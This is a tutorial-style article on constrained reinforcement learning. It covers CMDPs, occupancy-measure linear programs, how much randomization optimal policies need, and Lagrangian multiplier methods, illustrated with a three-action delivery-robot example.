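# Constrained reinforcement learning with several cost functions: Lagrangian and multi-objective formulations, and how a policy is selected

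## Rewards, costs and the constrained decision problem

Constrained reinforcement learning is the study of how to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much reward as possible while keeping each of several costs under a limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect a single numerical reward, but many practical problems involve more than one quantity. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, mentions a government that wants to slow a virus while keeping the economy productive, and the designers of an autonomous car, who must balance safety against efficiency and comfort. The formal model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, which comes from operations research. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, list routing in telecommunication networks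 and scheduling hospital admissions among its uses. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to robots, video-game characters and language models.

### States, actions and expected totals

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a decision-maker acting step by step in a partly random environment. At time t, the environment is in state s_t, and the decision-maker takes an action a_t and receives a reward r(s_t, a_t). The environment then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property). A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.

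Rewards arrive over time, so comparing two policies requires a total. The usual one gives less weight to later rewards, by means of a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1:

V_r(π) = E[ r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + … ]

The expectation E averages over the random starting state, state transitions and actions. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted sum of 10, because the weights sum to 1/(1 − γ). Chen and colleagues multiply the sum by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted average of the rewards at each step, so a reward of 1 at every step has the value 1. This rescaling does not change the ranking of policies.

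A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs c_1 to c_m, each a function of state and action just like the reward, and a threshold d_i for each cost. Put c_i in place of r in the sum above and the result is V_i(π), the expected total of cost i. The problem is then to

maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_i(π) ≤ d_i for every i from 1 to m.

The reward and the costs are the same kind of object here and differ only in their roles. Some authors, including Szepesvári, write the constraints as extra rewards that must stay above a threshold. Negating the extra rewards and their thresholds gives the form used here.

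### A delivery robot with three actions

For example, a robot might have a single state, so its actions never change its later situation. It has three actions and two costs, motor strain (cost 1) and nuisance to pedestrians (cost 2). All values are per step, and each cost has a threshold of 1.

| Action | Reward | Cost 1 | Cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive fast | 6 | 4 | 1 |
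| Take the short cut | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the robot must take the same action at every step. Driving fast just meets the limit on nuisance but puts four times the permitted strain on the motor. Taking the short cut puts little strain on the motor but causes five times the permitted nuisance. Only waiting meets both limits, but its reward is 0 because the robot never delivers anything.

If the robot drives fast at one step in ten, chosen at random, and waits otherwise, its reward is 0.6 per step and its costs are 0.4 and 0.1. This policy is better than waiting, but both costs are below their thresholds, so it cannot be the best available. Solving a small linear program gives the best policy.

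### Deterministic, stationary and mixture policies

A deterministic policy, such as "always wait", assigns one action to each state. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and may randomise, as when the robot drives fast at one step in ten. Every deterministic policy of this kind is also stationary. In a problem with one state and three actions, a stationary policy is a list of three probabilities.

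The operator can also randomise once each morning, with a one in ten chance that the robot drives fast all day and a nine in ten chance that it waits all day. This is a mixture policy, which draws one of several policies at the start of an episode (one run of the process from its beginning) and follows it throughout. Its expected values are again 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, so under the definition of a CMDP the operator has no reason to prefer either robot. The mixture policy might still be worse for the motor, because the strain is 4 at every step on a fast day.

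Letting the policy depend on the entire history of states and actions brings no advantage in a CMDP. Chen and colleagues cite a result from Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook that, if the costs have a lower bound, then for any history-dependent policy there is a stationary one that does at least as well on the objective and on every constraint at once. The same holds for mixtures of stationary policies. In an MDP without constraints, one can also restrict the search to deterministic policies. The robot example shows that this restriction fails once there are thresholds, so a CMDP may need a randomized policy.

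Randomized decisions are awkward for anyone who has to defend them afterwards. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that chooses at random what each customer sees, and expects questions about accountability and explanation that a carefully recorded random seed would not answer. Deterministic policies therefore remain appealing, even where they collect much less reward.

### Feasibility and room to spare

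A policy is feasible if it meets every constraint, and a CMDP is feasible if at least one such policy exists. Checking whether a CMDP is feasible is tractable when stationary policies are allowed and all costs share one discount factor, because it reduces to checking whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the problem is NP-hard, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

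The proof, which Szepesvári takes from the operations researcher Eugene Feinberg, shows that checking feasibility would also determine whether a directed graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a tour through every vertex exactly once, which is a classic hard problem. Each of the graph's N vertices becomes a state, each outgoing edge becomes an action, and the process incurs a cost of 1 whenever it leaves the starting vertex. A deterministic policy that follows a Hamiltonian cycle leaves the start at times 0, N, 2N and so on, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ^N). Conversely, a deterministic policy with exactly that total must take N steps to return to the start, and it cannot repeat a vertex on the way because it would then loop without ever returning. Two constraints, one on the cost and one on its negative, fix the total at this value, so a feasible deterministic policy exists exactly when the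 graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. Feinberg also proved that checking feasibility becomes NP-hard when there are many constraints, each with its own discount factor.

Much of the theory needs slightly more than feasibility. Slater's condition holds if some policy satisfies every constraint strictly, so that V_i(π) < d_i for all i. The robot's problem meets this condition because waiting stays below each threshold by a full unit. If both thresholds were lowered to 0, waiting would still be feasible, but no policy would have slack, since any positive probability of moving would violate a constraint. The slack matters in the Lagrangian formulation because it keeps the multipliers on the costs finite. According to *A convex programming approach for discrete-time Markov decision processes* (2019), if any policy satisfies the condition, then so does a stationary randomised one.

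### What an expected total leaves open

The expectations in a CMDP include an average over starting states, which can affect which policy is best. Szepesvári gives an example, restated here in terms of costs, with two states, left and right, and γ = 0, so that only the first step counts. On the left one can stay, for reward 0 and cost 0, or move right, for reward 1 and cost 1. On the right one can only stay, for reward 1 and cost −1. The expected cost must not exceed 0. If the process always starts on the left, moving is not allowed. If it starts there three times in four, the negative cost from the remaining starts offsets some movement, and the best policy moves with probability 1/3. If it starts there half the time, the policy can always move. The best choice on the left therefore depends on how often the process starts on the right, so, unlike in an MDP without constraints, no single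 stationary policy is best for every starting distribution.

A constraint on expected total cost also averages over episodes and over time. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint, including two stricter ones. An almost-sure constraint on the total requires the total cost of every episode to stay under the threshold, with probability one. An instantaneous constraint requires the cost to stay under a threshold at every step.

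If the limit of 1 applies at every step, the robot can only wait. If it applies to every episode instead, then with γ = 0.9, three fast steps at the start already bring motor strain to 4(1 − 0.9³), or about 1.08, which is over the limit. The policy that drives fast with probability 0.1 at each step starts this way in one episode in a thousand, so it violates the constraint, as does every stationary policy that ever drives fast. A policy that tracked the strain accumulated so far could drive fast twice and then hold back.

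Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, make the same point with an even smaller process. Going left brings reward and one unit of damage, going right ends the episode, and total damage must never exceed a budget Δ. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right. A stationary policy cannot track past damage, so the only feasible one goes right at once. They add the remaining budget to the state, which makes stationary policies sufficient again.

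Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that low costs early in an episode can offset high costs later. A robot's policy may therefore have an acceptable expected cost from the depot but be dangerous once the robot enters a narrow passage full of people. Gan and Mandal require the expected cost still to come to meet a bound after every history that can occur. In one of their examples, two starting states lead to the same third state, where the bound permits a rewarding action after one start but not after the other. A stationary policy cannot distinguish the two cases and earns nothing, while a policy with memory earns γ/2. Finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy for such problems is NP-hard, but they give a polynomial-time method for finding a policy with memory whose reward is within a chosen tolerance of the best and which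 may exceed each bound by a small amount.

These forms are related but not interchangeable. Suppose the cost counts the steps spent in a dangerous region. The expected count is never smaller than the probability of entering the region at least once, so a cap on the expected count also caps the probability, as Wachi and colleagues show. The converse fails. A robot that enters the region in one episode out of a hundred and stays for fifty steps has a 1 per cent chance of entering but an expected count of 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the two formulations as connected but not equivalent.

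The expected total remains the standard form of constraint, partly because stricter forms reduce the reward, as Wachi and colleagues note. The main reason they give is that expected totals are linear. When reward and cost share a discount factor, the expected total of r + λc is V_r + λV_c for any number λ, so whatever works for a single reward also works for a weighted combination. About half the algorithms in their survey are for constraints of this form. These constraints give only a statistical guarantee, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) cautions, and a chemical plant with a maximum temperature may well need a stronger one. From here on, a constraint means a constraint on an expected total unless the text specifies otherwise.

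### Why not simply penalise the costs?

Instead of imposing constraints, engineers often subtract a penalty, w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2, from the reward and train on the result, but they must choose the weights by hand, and suitable weights are hard to find. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the idea that maximising one cumulative number can capture every goal, seems to support this practice.

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how hard it is to find penalty weights that work as requirements are added. Their simulated agent had to navigate to a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven values for each penalty weight, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale,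 and trained a new agent for every combination. With the marker requirement alone, all seven agents complied and many also navigated well. When they added the lava requirement, two of the 49 agents met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents did.

The 343 failed runs used a coarse grid of weights in a single environment, so they do not prove that no good weights exist. Roy and colleagues concede that expertise or a cleverer search would help. But the number of weight combinations grows exponentially with the number of requirements, and testing each one takes a full training run.

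Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain why finding a suitable penalty weight takes trial and error. A weight sets the exchange rate between reward and cost, and determines the final level of the cost only indirectly. In their deep learning example, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and it took seven training runs with different weights to get near that target. A threshold is in the same units as the cost, so anyone can check whether the finished system meets it. They also argue that thresholds help with accountability, because raising one visibly relaxes a requirement, while lowering a penalty weight looks like tuning.

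Choosing thresholds can also involve guesswork. Roy and colleagues mention earlier experimenters who had to train an unconstrained agent first to learn the normal range of costs. Roy and colleagues avoid this by setting the cost to 1 when a given behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. The value per step is then the discounted share of time that the agent spends on the behaviour, so a threshold of 0.01 means at most 1 per cent. When a cost is only a preference, with no required level, Ramirez and colleagues agree that a penalty may work perfectly well.

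The most common way of solving a CMDP still uses weights. It multiplies each cost by a weight, subtracts the weighted costs from the reward, and adjusts the weights until the constraints hold. With the weights fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP with one reward, which always has an optimal deterministic policy. But the robot's only deterministic policy that meets the thresholds is to wait, which earns nothing, while some randomized policies meet them and earn more. Finding the weights therefore doesn't settle which policy to use.

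## 1960s to 1996: linear programming and how much randomness an optimal policy needs

Operations researchers solved constrained decision problems without penalty weights decades before machine learning researchers studied them. They wrote the problem as a linear program, in which a linear function is maximised subject to linear equations and inequalities. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the idea to 1960, when d'Epenoux gave a linear program for discounted Markov decision processes, and De Ghellinck and Manne gave programs for long-run average rewards. Manne (1960), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, worked from an inventory problem. He left open whether the method would save computation, but found its link to dynamic programming interesting either way.

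Linear programming is one of several methods for solving an MDP without constraints. It has a clear advantage when there are constraints, because each threshold adds just one inequality. Cyrus Derman studied an early problem of this kind in *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure* (1963). He looked for the rule that keeps a deteriorating system running longest between replacements, while the probability of having to replace it from certain undesirable states stays under a given limit.

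### From action probabilities to shares of time

The linear program has different unknowns from the ones a reader might expect. They are not the probabilities of each action in each state, but the amounts of time the process spends on each state-action pair. The occupancy measure of a policy π records these amounts:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) [ P(s_0 = s, a_0 = a) + γ P(s_1 = s, a_1 = a) + γ² P(s_2 = s, a_2 = a) + … ]

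Each x(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. The shares are nonnegative and sum to 1. To get the expected reward, multiply each share by the reward for that pair and add up the results. The same recipe gives every cost:

V_r(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and V_i(π) = Σ x(s, a) c_i(s, a)

From here on, all values and thresholds include the factor 1 − γ, so they can be read as amounts per step. Both formulas are inner products with the same vector x, so all m + 1 values are linear in x and depend on the policy only through x.

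The discounted share of time a process spends in each state is generally not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose a process starts in a left-hand state, where at each step it can stay or move right for good, and γ = 0.9. The left-hand state's share is 1 if the process never moves and 0.1 if it moves at once. If it moves with probability one half at each step, the share is about 0.18, whereas a linear relationship would give 0.55.

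Some lists of shares are impossible, because a process can only spend time in a state after starting there or arriving from somewhere. With μ(s) for the probability of starting in state s, every occupancy measure satisfies one flow constraint per state:

Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The left side is the share of time in s. The right side adds up the time due to starting there and the time due to arriving from each pair (s′, a′). Conversely, as Szepesvári notes, any nonnegative x that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. The constrained problem therefore becomes:

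maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)
subject to the flow constraint for every state s,
Σ x(s, a) c_i(s, a) ≤ d_i for every cost i,
and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

The solution also contains a policy. In each state, choose action a with probability

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b).

If the denominator is zero, the process never visits the state and any action will do.

The delivery robot has a single state, so its flow constraint only requires the shares to sum to 1. If f, k and w are the shares of driving fast, taking the short cut and waiting, the program is to maximise 6f + 5k subject to 4f ≤ 1, f + 5k ≤ 1, f + k + w = 1 and no negative shares. The limit on motor strain caps f at 0.25. At that value, the limit on nuisance allows k to be at most 0.15, and waiting takes the remaining 0.60. The reward is 6 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.15 = 2.25, and both costs equal 1.

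No policy can earn more than 2.25. The nuisance limit gives 5k ≤ 1 − f, so the reward is at most 1 + 5f, and the strain limit keeps 5f to at most 1.25. Driving fast at one step in ten earned only 0.6.

### Why stationary policies suffice

The linear program also explains why a CMDP never needs a policy with memory, a fact that the previous section took from Altman's textbook. Take any policy, however intricate its use of the past, and compute its occupancy measure x. Then build a stationary policy π′ from x with the division above. Writing q(s) for the original policy's share of time in state s, each x(s′, a′) equals q(s′) π′(a′ | s′), and the flow constraints turn into

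q(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} q(s′) P′(s | s′),

where P′ gives the transition probabilities under π′. Because γ is less than 1, this system has exactly one solution. The state shares of π′ also solve it, so they must equal q. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy measure, the same reward and the same costs.

A policy and its stationary counterpart can still behave very differently. With γ = 0.9, a robot that drives fast at the first step and then waits forever spends a discounted share of 0.1 on driving fast. Its stationary counterpart keeps driving fast at one step in ten on average, forever. Both policies have the same expected discounted reward and costs in a CMDP with this discount factor.

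Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, showed how to match the original policy more closely. For any history-dependent rule, they construct one that depends only on the current state and the time. At time t in state j, the new rule takes each action with the probability that the original rule takes it, given that the process is in j at time t. By induction on t, each state-action pair has the same probability under both rules at every time. The two rules therefore have equal expected costs for any weighting of the steps, even if different costs have different discount factors, but the new rule may change from step to step. Derman and Strauch wanted this result for problems with linear constraints on long-run averages, where Derman had already found cases that no stationary rule solves.

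Kallenberg gives an example of such a case. The reward is the long-run share of time spent in a final state that the process never leaves, and a constraint caps this share at one half. In 7 starts out of 16, the process begins in the final state or can go there at the first step. In the other 9, it begins in a waiting state, where it can stay or move to the final state. A stationary policy that moves with any positive probability is certain to move eventually, so the share becomes 1, above the cap. A stationary policy that never moves reaches 7/16. The best policy moves with probability 1/9 at the first step and always stays put after that, which gives a share of one half.

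This difficulty arises when a process can settle into separate groups of states. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Kallenberg, 1984) gives an algorithm for such processes, but the policy it produces may have to vary over time. According to Kallenberg, discounted problems always have a stationary optimal policy.

### One extra action per constraint

The flow constraints enclose a region with flat sides and corners. Its corners are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies, a result that Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum recall from earlier literature in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*. A linear function on such a region reaches its maximum at some corner, so an MDP without constraints has an optimal deterministic policy. For the robot, the region is a triangle whose corners are "always wait", "always drive fast" and "always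 take the short cut".

Thresholds cut off parts of the region and create new corners along the cuts. The robot's two limits remove most of the triangle, leaving a piece with four corners. One is still "always wait". The other three are randomised policies: one drives fast at one step in four and otherwise waits (reward 1.5), one takes the short cut at one step in five and otherwise waits (reward 1), and the third is the optimal policy.

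The number of equations in the linear program limits how much randomness a corner can need. Adding a slack variable, the unused part of the threshold, turns each cost inequality into an equation. The program then has one equation for each of the N states and one for each of the m costs. At a corner, the columns of coefficients belonging to the positive variables are linearly independent, so at most N + m variables are positive. Each state that the process visits needs at least one action with a positive share, which leaves at most m positive variables for extra actions. Unvisited states do not loosen this bound, because their equations involve none of the positive variables.

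With one state and two costs, the robot's solution can have at most three positive variables, and it needs all three. If a constraint doesn't hold exactly, its slack is positive and counts as one of the three, so only constraints that hold exactly can force the policy to randomise. Without the limit on nuisance, the robot would drive fast a quarter of the time and take the short cut otherwise, for a reward of 5.25, using only one more action than a deterministic policy.

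The bound does not grow with the number of states, so a problem with a million states and three costs has an optimal policy that randomises in at most three states. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved this for long-run averages when every deterministic policy leads to a single recurring group of states. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extended the bound to countably many states. The bound holds for at least one optimal policy, but not necessarily for all of them. If several corners tie for the best value, the points between them are also optimal, and their policies may randomise in more states.

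Kolesar (1967), in *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*, studied when to replace ageing machines under a single constraint, a cap on the probability of failure in service. The optimal policy is a "randomized control limit rule", under which the operator keeps the machine while its wear is below a limit, replaces it above the limit, and randomises between the two at the limit.

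### Policies that stop randomising

In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved the bound for discounted problems with countably many states. Earlier work had covered only particular cases. If some policy meets all m constraints, then some optimal stationary policy uses at most m more actions than a deterministic policy.

They were not satisfied with this, because a stationary policy with even one random choice may have to repeat that choice forever. Their second theorem supplies an optimal policy that becomes deterministic and stationary after finitely many steps. Before then, the policy may randomise and change over time, but randomisation adds at most m actions, counted over all times and states together. Changes over time also add at most m actions. They had introduced such policies for problems with several discount factors in *Constrained Markov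 Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995), where they wrote that these policies have a "pleasing aesthetic property".

The robot has such a policy when γ = 0.9. It drives fast at the first two steps. At the third, it drives fast with probability 20/27 and otherwise takes the short cut. It takes the short cut at the fourth step. At the fifth, it takes the short cut with probability about 0.855 and otherwise waits. From the sixth step on, it always waits. This policy makes two random choices in total, and the discounted shares are again 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60. A delivery company would probably dislike having all the work done in the first five steps, but the definition of a discounted CMDP does not penalize this.

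### Drawing once per episode

An operator can also randomise over whole policies. The corners of the region are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, so every occupancy measure is a weighted average of these, and some mixture of deterministic policies achieves the optimal value. The weights in such a mixture solve a second linear program, which has one equation making them sum to 1 and one row per cost. Each corner of this program's feasible region has at most m + 1 positive weights, so an optimal mixture needs at most m + 1 deterministic policies. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved this bound. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, proved a version for undiscounted, nonnegative costs and much more general state spaces.

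For the robot, the mixture's weights are the same as the action probabilities. Each morning, the operator draws "drive fast all day" with probability 0.25, "take the short cut all day" with probability 0.15 and "wait all day" with probability 0.60. With more than one state, the weights usually differ from the action probabilities. In the process that starts on the left and moves right with probability one half at each step, the equivalent mixture with γ = 0.9 stays on the left for good with probability 1/11. This weight is small because a policy that never leaves spends much more discounted time on the left.

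Listing every deterministic policy is impractical in a large problem, since 20 states with three actions each give about 3.5 billion of them. Denardo and colleagues showed in 2008 how to split a stationary policy into a mixture of deterministic policies without listing them all. Their algorithm starts with a deterministic policy that uses only actions with positive shares. It gives this policy the largest weight that the shares allow, which uses up the share of some action in some state. It then switches to another action in that state and repeats with the remaining shares.

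Each policy in the resulting sequence differs from the one before in exactly one state, and the mixture still needs no more than m + 1 of them. This makes the policies easier to compare, although the sequence sometimes has to include a policy with weight zero. In one example with two states, the process never leaves the state it starts in, and the stationary policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in each state. Every way to split this policy mixes two policies that differ in both states, so a third policy with weight zero has to come between them in the sequence. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012) is the journal version and applies the algorithm to an optimal stationary policy of a constrained problem.

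The robot now has three optimal policies, each with an expected reward of 2.25 and expected costs of 1, but single episodes look quite different under each. In the table, γ is 0.9 and the threshold for each total is 1.

| How the robot randomises | Standard deviation of strain | Standard deviation of nuisance | Highest strain in an episode | Highest nuisance in an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per episode | 1.73 | 1.73 | 4 | 5 |
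| At every step | 0.40 | 0.40 | close to 4, but very rarely | close to 5, but very rarely |
| Twice, then never again | 0.14 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 1.29 |

If the operator draws once per episode, one episode in four puts four times the permitted strain on the motor. Drawing at every step lets high and low costs within an episode partly cancel out, but the average equals the limit, so many episodes still exceed it, mostly by a modest amount. With γ = 0.99, more steps count towards the total, so the standard deviation falls to about 0.12 when drawing at every step, but it stays at 1.73 when drawing once per episode.

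A policy with memory can reproduce the mixture's episodes exactly, which no stationary policy can do. The robot draws its first action with probabilities 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60, then repeats that action for the rest of the episode. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, proved in general that for any initial draw among policies, there is a single rule that gives the whole process the same probabilities.

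### Randomising over a road network

Randomness is less of a problem when many copies of the process run at once and only their combined cost matters, as in highway maintenance. Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982), in *A Statewide Pavement Management System*, describe a system for choosing maintenance policies for each mile of Arizona's 7,400-mile highway network, which models pavement wear as a Markov process. Wang and Zaniewski (1996), in *20/30 Hindsight*, explain that a linear program minimises the total cost of keeping the network at specified standards.

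For a road network, an occupancy measure can represent the proportion of roads in each condition that receive each treatment. Resurfacing roads in a given condition with probability 0.3 then means resurfacing about 30 per cent of the miles in that condition, so no road's treatment has to be decided at random. The program does not specify which miles to resurface, so engineers must decide that another way. Golabi and colleagues report savings of 14 million dollars in the first year, 1980–81, almost a third of the state's preservation budget, and forecast savings of 101 million dollars over the next four years.

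The same reasoning would not apply to the robots' motors. If a thousand robots each drew a policy once, total strain across the fleet would be close to its expected level, but about 250 motors would take four times the allowed strain.

### Why the starting distribution matters

The starting distribution μ appears in the flow constraints, which is why the best policy in Szepesvári's two-state example from the previous section depends on μ. In that example, γ was 0, moving right had a cost of 1, and starting on the right had a cost of −1. The probability of starting on the left and moving right can therefore be at most the probability of starting on the right, 1 − μ(left). Dividing by μ(left) gives the best probability of moving right from the left state, (1 − μ(left)) / μ(left), capped at 1. For μ(left) = 3/4, this is 1/3, as before. Because the best policy can depend on μ, Kallenberg fixes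 the starting distribution before looking for an optimal policy.

An operator who solves the problem again partway through can therefore get a different answer. Before the process starts, when it has a three in four chance of starting in the left-hand state, the best policy is to move from that state with probability 1/3. If the operator then sees that it has started on the left and solves the program again with μ(left) = 1, the best policy is never to move. Both answers are correct, but the first limits the expected cost averaged over the possible starting states, and the second limits it for this start alone.

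## 1985 to 1999: pricing each cost with a Lagrange multiplier

The linear program for a CMDP handles every state and action at once, which takes a lot of computation in large problems. MDPs without constraints can be solved with less computation by dynamic programming, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. *A Gradient-Aware Search Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Khairy, Balaprakash and Cai, 2020) quotes an estimate that dynamic programming can handle about a hundred times as many states as linear programming. But dynamic programming works with a single reward, and its updates cannot include a limit on an expected total. Lagrange multipliers avoid this problem by replacing each limit with a penalty per unit of cost.

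Bellman (1956), in *Dynamic Programming and Lagrange Multipliers*, had already combined the two methods to divide resources among several activities under M limits. Dynamic programming alone has to tabulate the best result for every combination of the M remaining budgets, which soon exceeded the memory of 1950s computers. Bellman attached multipliers to some of the limits, which left a smaller table for the others, and then varied the multipliers to find which limits they corresponded to. He noted that multipliers are closely connected with "marginal returns" and prices, so people who know an applied problem often have a reasonable first guess.

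### From limits to prices

For a CMDP with m costs, choose a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 for each cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − Σ_i λ_i (V_i(π) − d_i).

It subtracts λ_i for every unit by which cost i exceeds its threshold, and adds λ_i for every unit by which the cost stays below. Since all the totals share one discount factor, they combine into a single total:

L(π, λ) = (expected total of r − Σ_i λ_i c_i under π) + Σ_i λ_i d_i.

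The last sum does not depend on the policy, so maximising the Lagrangian with the multipliers fixed amounts to solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − Σ_i λ_i c_i. Dynamic programming can solve it.

The dual function D(λ) is the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. It is never lower than the best reward in the constrained problem, because if a policy meets every threshold, each V_i(π) − d_i is zero or negative. The policy's Lagrangian is then at least as large as its reward, and D(λ) is at least as large as that Lagrangian.

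For the delivery robot, suppose both multipliers are 0.5. The weighted rewards are then 0 for waiting, 6 − 2 − 0.5 = 3.5 for driving fast and 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 for the short cut. Driving fast has the highest weighted reward, and D is 3.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.5, so no policy within the limits can earn more than 4.5 per step. The true maximum is 2.25, and other multipliers give tighter bounds. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the lowest bound.

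### One cost: a critical multiplier and a biased coin

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, analyzed the case of a single cost. They used long-run averages because computers and communication networks process so many jobs in a short time that discounting hardly matters. Their process has finitely many states, one of which can be reached from every other state under every deterministic policy.

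They first showed that the reward and the cost of the best policy never rise as the multiplier rises. Take two multipliers λ < λ′, with best policies g and g′. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own multiplier:

V_r(g) − λ V_1(g) ≥ V_r(g′) − λ V_1(g′)
V_r(g′) − λ′ V_1(g′) ≥ V_r(g) − λ′ V_1(g)

Adding the two lines gives (λ′ − λ)(V_1(g) − V_1(g′)) ≥ 0, so g′ has no higher cost than g. The first line then implies that g′ has no higher reward either.

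An operator can raise the multiplier from zero until the best policy meets the constraint. The value at which this happens is called the critical multiplier, and it is finite if some policy satisfies the constraint strictly.

Suppose motor strain has a threshold of 1 and nuisance has none. Driving fast has a weighted reward of 6 − 4λ, and the short cut has 5 because it puts no strain on the motor. The robot drives fast when λ is below the critical multiplier of 0.25 and takes the short cut when λ is above it. At that point the strain drops from 4 to 0, without ever equalling the threshold.

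Beutler and Ross fill the jump with a coin toss. If a policy f maximises the weighted total at some multiplier λ and its cost exactly equals the threshold d_1, then f solves the constrained problem. For any other policy u that complies,

V_r(f) ≥ V_r(u) + λ (d_1 − V_1(u)) ≥ V_r(u).

We still have to find such an f. Sometimes a deterministic policy has a cost exactly equal to the threshold. Otherwise, two deterministic policies are both best at the critical multiplier, one with a cost above the threshold and one below. The operator tosses a biased coin at every step to choose which of them to follow. The long-run cost changes continuously with the bias, from above the threshold to below it, so some bias makes the cost equal to the threshold. For the robot, the right probability of driving fast is 1/4, as in the linear program's solution without the nuisance limit.

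With more than one state, finding the coin's bias takes care because the cost does not generally change in proportion to it. Beutler and Ross warn that tossing a coin between two equally good policies can do worse than either one. A policy can reach the best long-run average while choosing badly in states it eventually stops visiting, and tossing a coin may keep returning the process to those states. Their construction avoids this by using policies that choose well in every state.

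*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, for a single constraint on long-run averages, a "round-robin type" policy with no randomness is also optimal. For example, the robot could drive fast at every fourth step and take the short cut at the other three, which gives an average strain of exactly 1.

Beutler and Ross also considered what happens when their assumptions fail. If the best unconstrained policy already satisfies the constraint, the multiplier is zero. If no deterministic policy satisfies it, no policy does. If some policy can satisfy it, but only with no slack, the critical multiplier can be infinite, because they allow infinitely many actions. For example, suppose a machine with a single state can run at any speed a from 0 to 1, for a reward of √a and a cost of a, and the threshold is 0. The only speed that meets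 the constraint is 0. But at any multiplier λ of at least 1/2, the best speed is 1/(4λ²), which is always above 0, so no finite multiplier is large enough to enforce the constraint.

### Searching for one price

With one cost, the multiplier is a single number. One can search for its critical value by solving the MDP at a trial multiplier, checking whether the best policy meets the constraint, and then ruling out either the smaller multipliers or the larger ones. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) gives a method that halves the remaining interval at each step. It applies to problems with an entropy bonus, which rewards random choices and smooths the dual function.

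Without the bonus, the dual function has kinks. For the robot with only a strain limit, it is 6 − 3λ for λ up to 0.25 and 5 + λ for larger λ. Its slope is the slack, which is the threshold minus the cost of the best policy at that λ. The slope jumps from −3 to 1 at the kink and is never zero, so a search that stops only at zero slope would run forever.

Khairy and colleagues use the kinks in their method, which keeps one multiplier that is too low and one that is high enough. It draws a straight line through each, with the slope found there, and then tries the multiplier where the lines cross. The robot's two lines cross at 0.25, so the first multiplier tried is the correct one. In their experiments with a grid-world robot and a drone-based wireless network, the method converged faster than repeated halving.

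### Why several prices need a joint search

With two costs, raising one multiplier can undo the effect of raising the other. When both multipliers are zero, the robot drives fast, with strain 4 and nuisance 1. Raising the strain multiplier just above 0.25 makes the short cut better, which lowers strain to 0 but raises nuisance to 5. Raising the nuisance multiplier slightly then makes driving fast better again, and strain returns to 4.

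Solving for each limit separately also gives the wrong multipliers. If strain is the only limited cost, its multiplier is 0.25. If nuisance is the only one, its multiplier is 0, because driving fast just meets that limit. With both limits, the best multipliers are 1.25 for strain and 1 for nuisance.

Even so, the dual function has a simple shape. For any fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a linear function of the multipliers plus a constant. An MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, so D(λ) is the highest of finitely many such functions, one per deterministic policy. It is therefore convex and piecewise linear, however many costs there are. Khairy and colleagues proved this for one cost by expanding the updates of dynamic programming. For the robot with both limits,

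D(λ) = the largest of λ_1 + λ_2 (wait), 6 − 3λ_1 (drive fast) and 5 + λ_1 − 4λ_2 (short cut).

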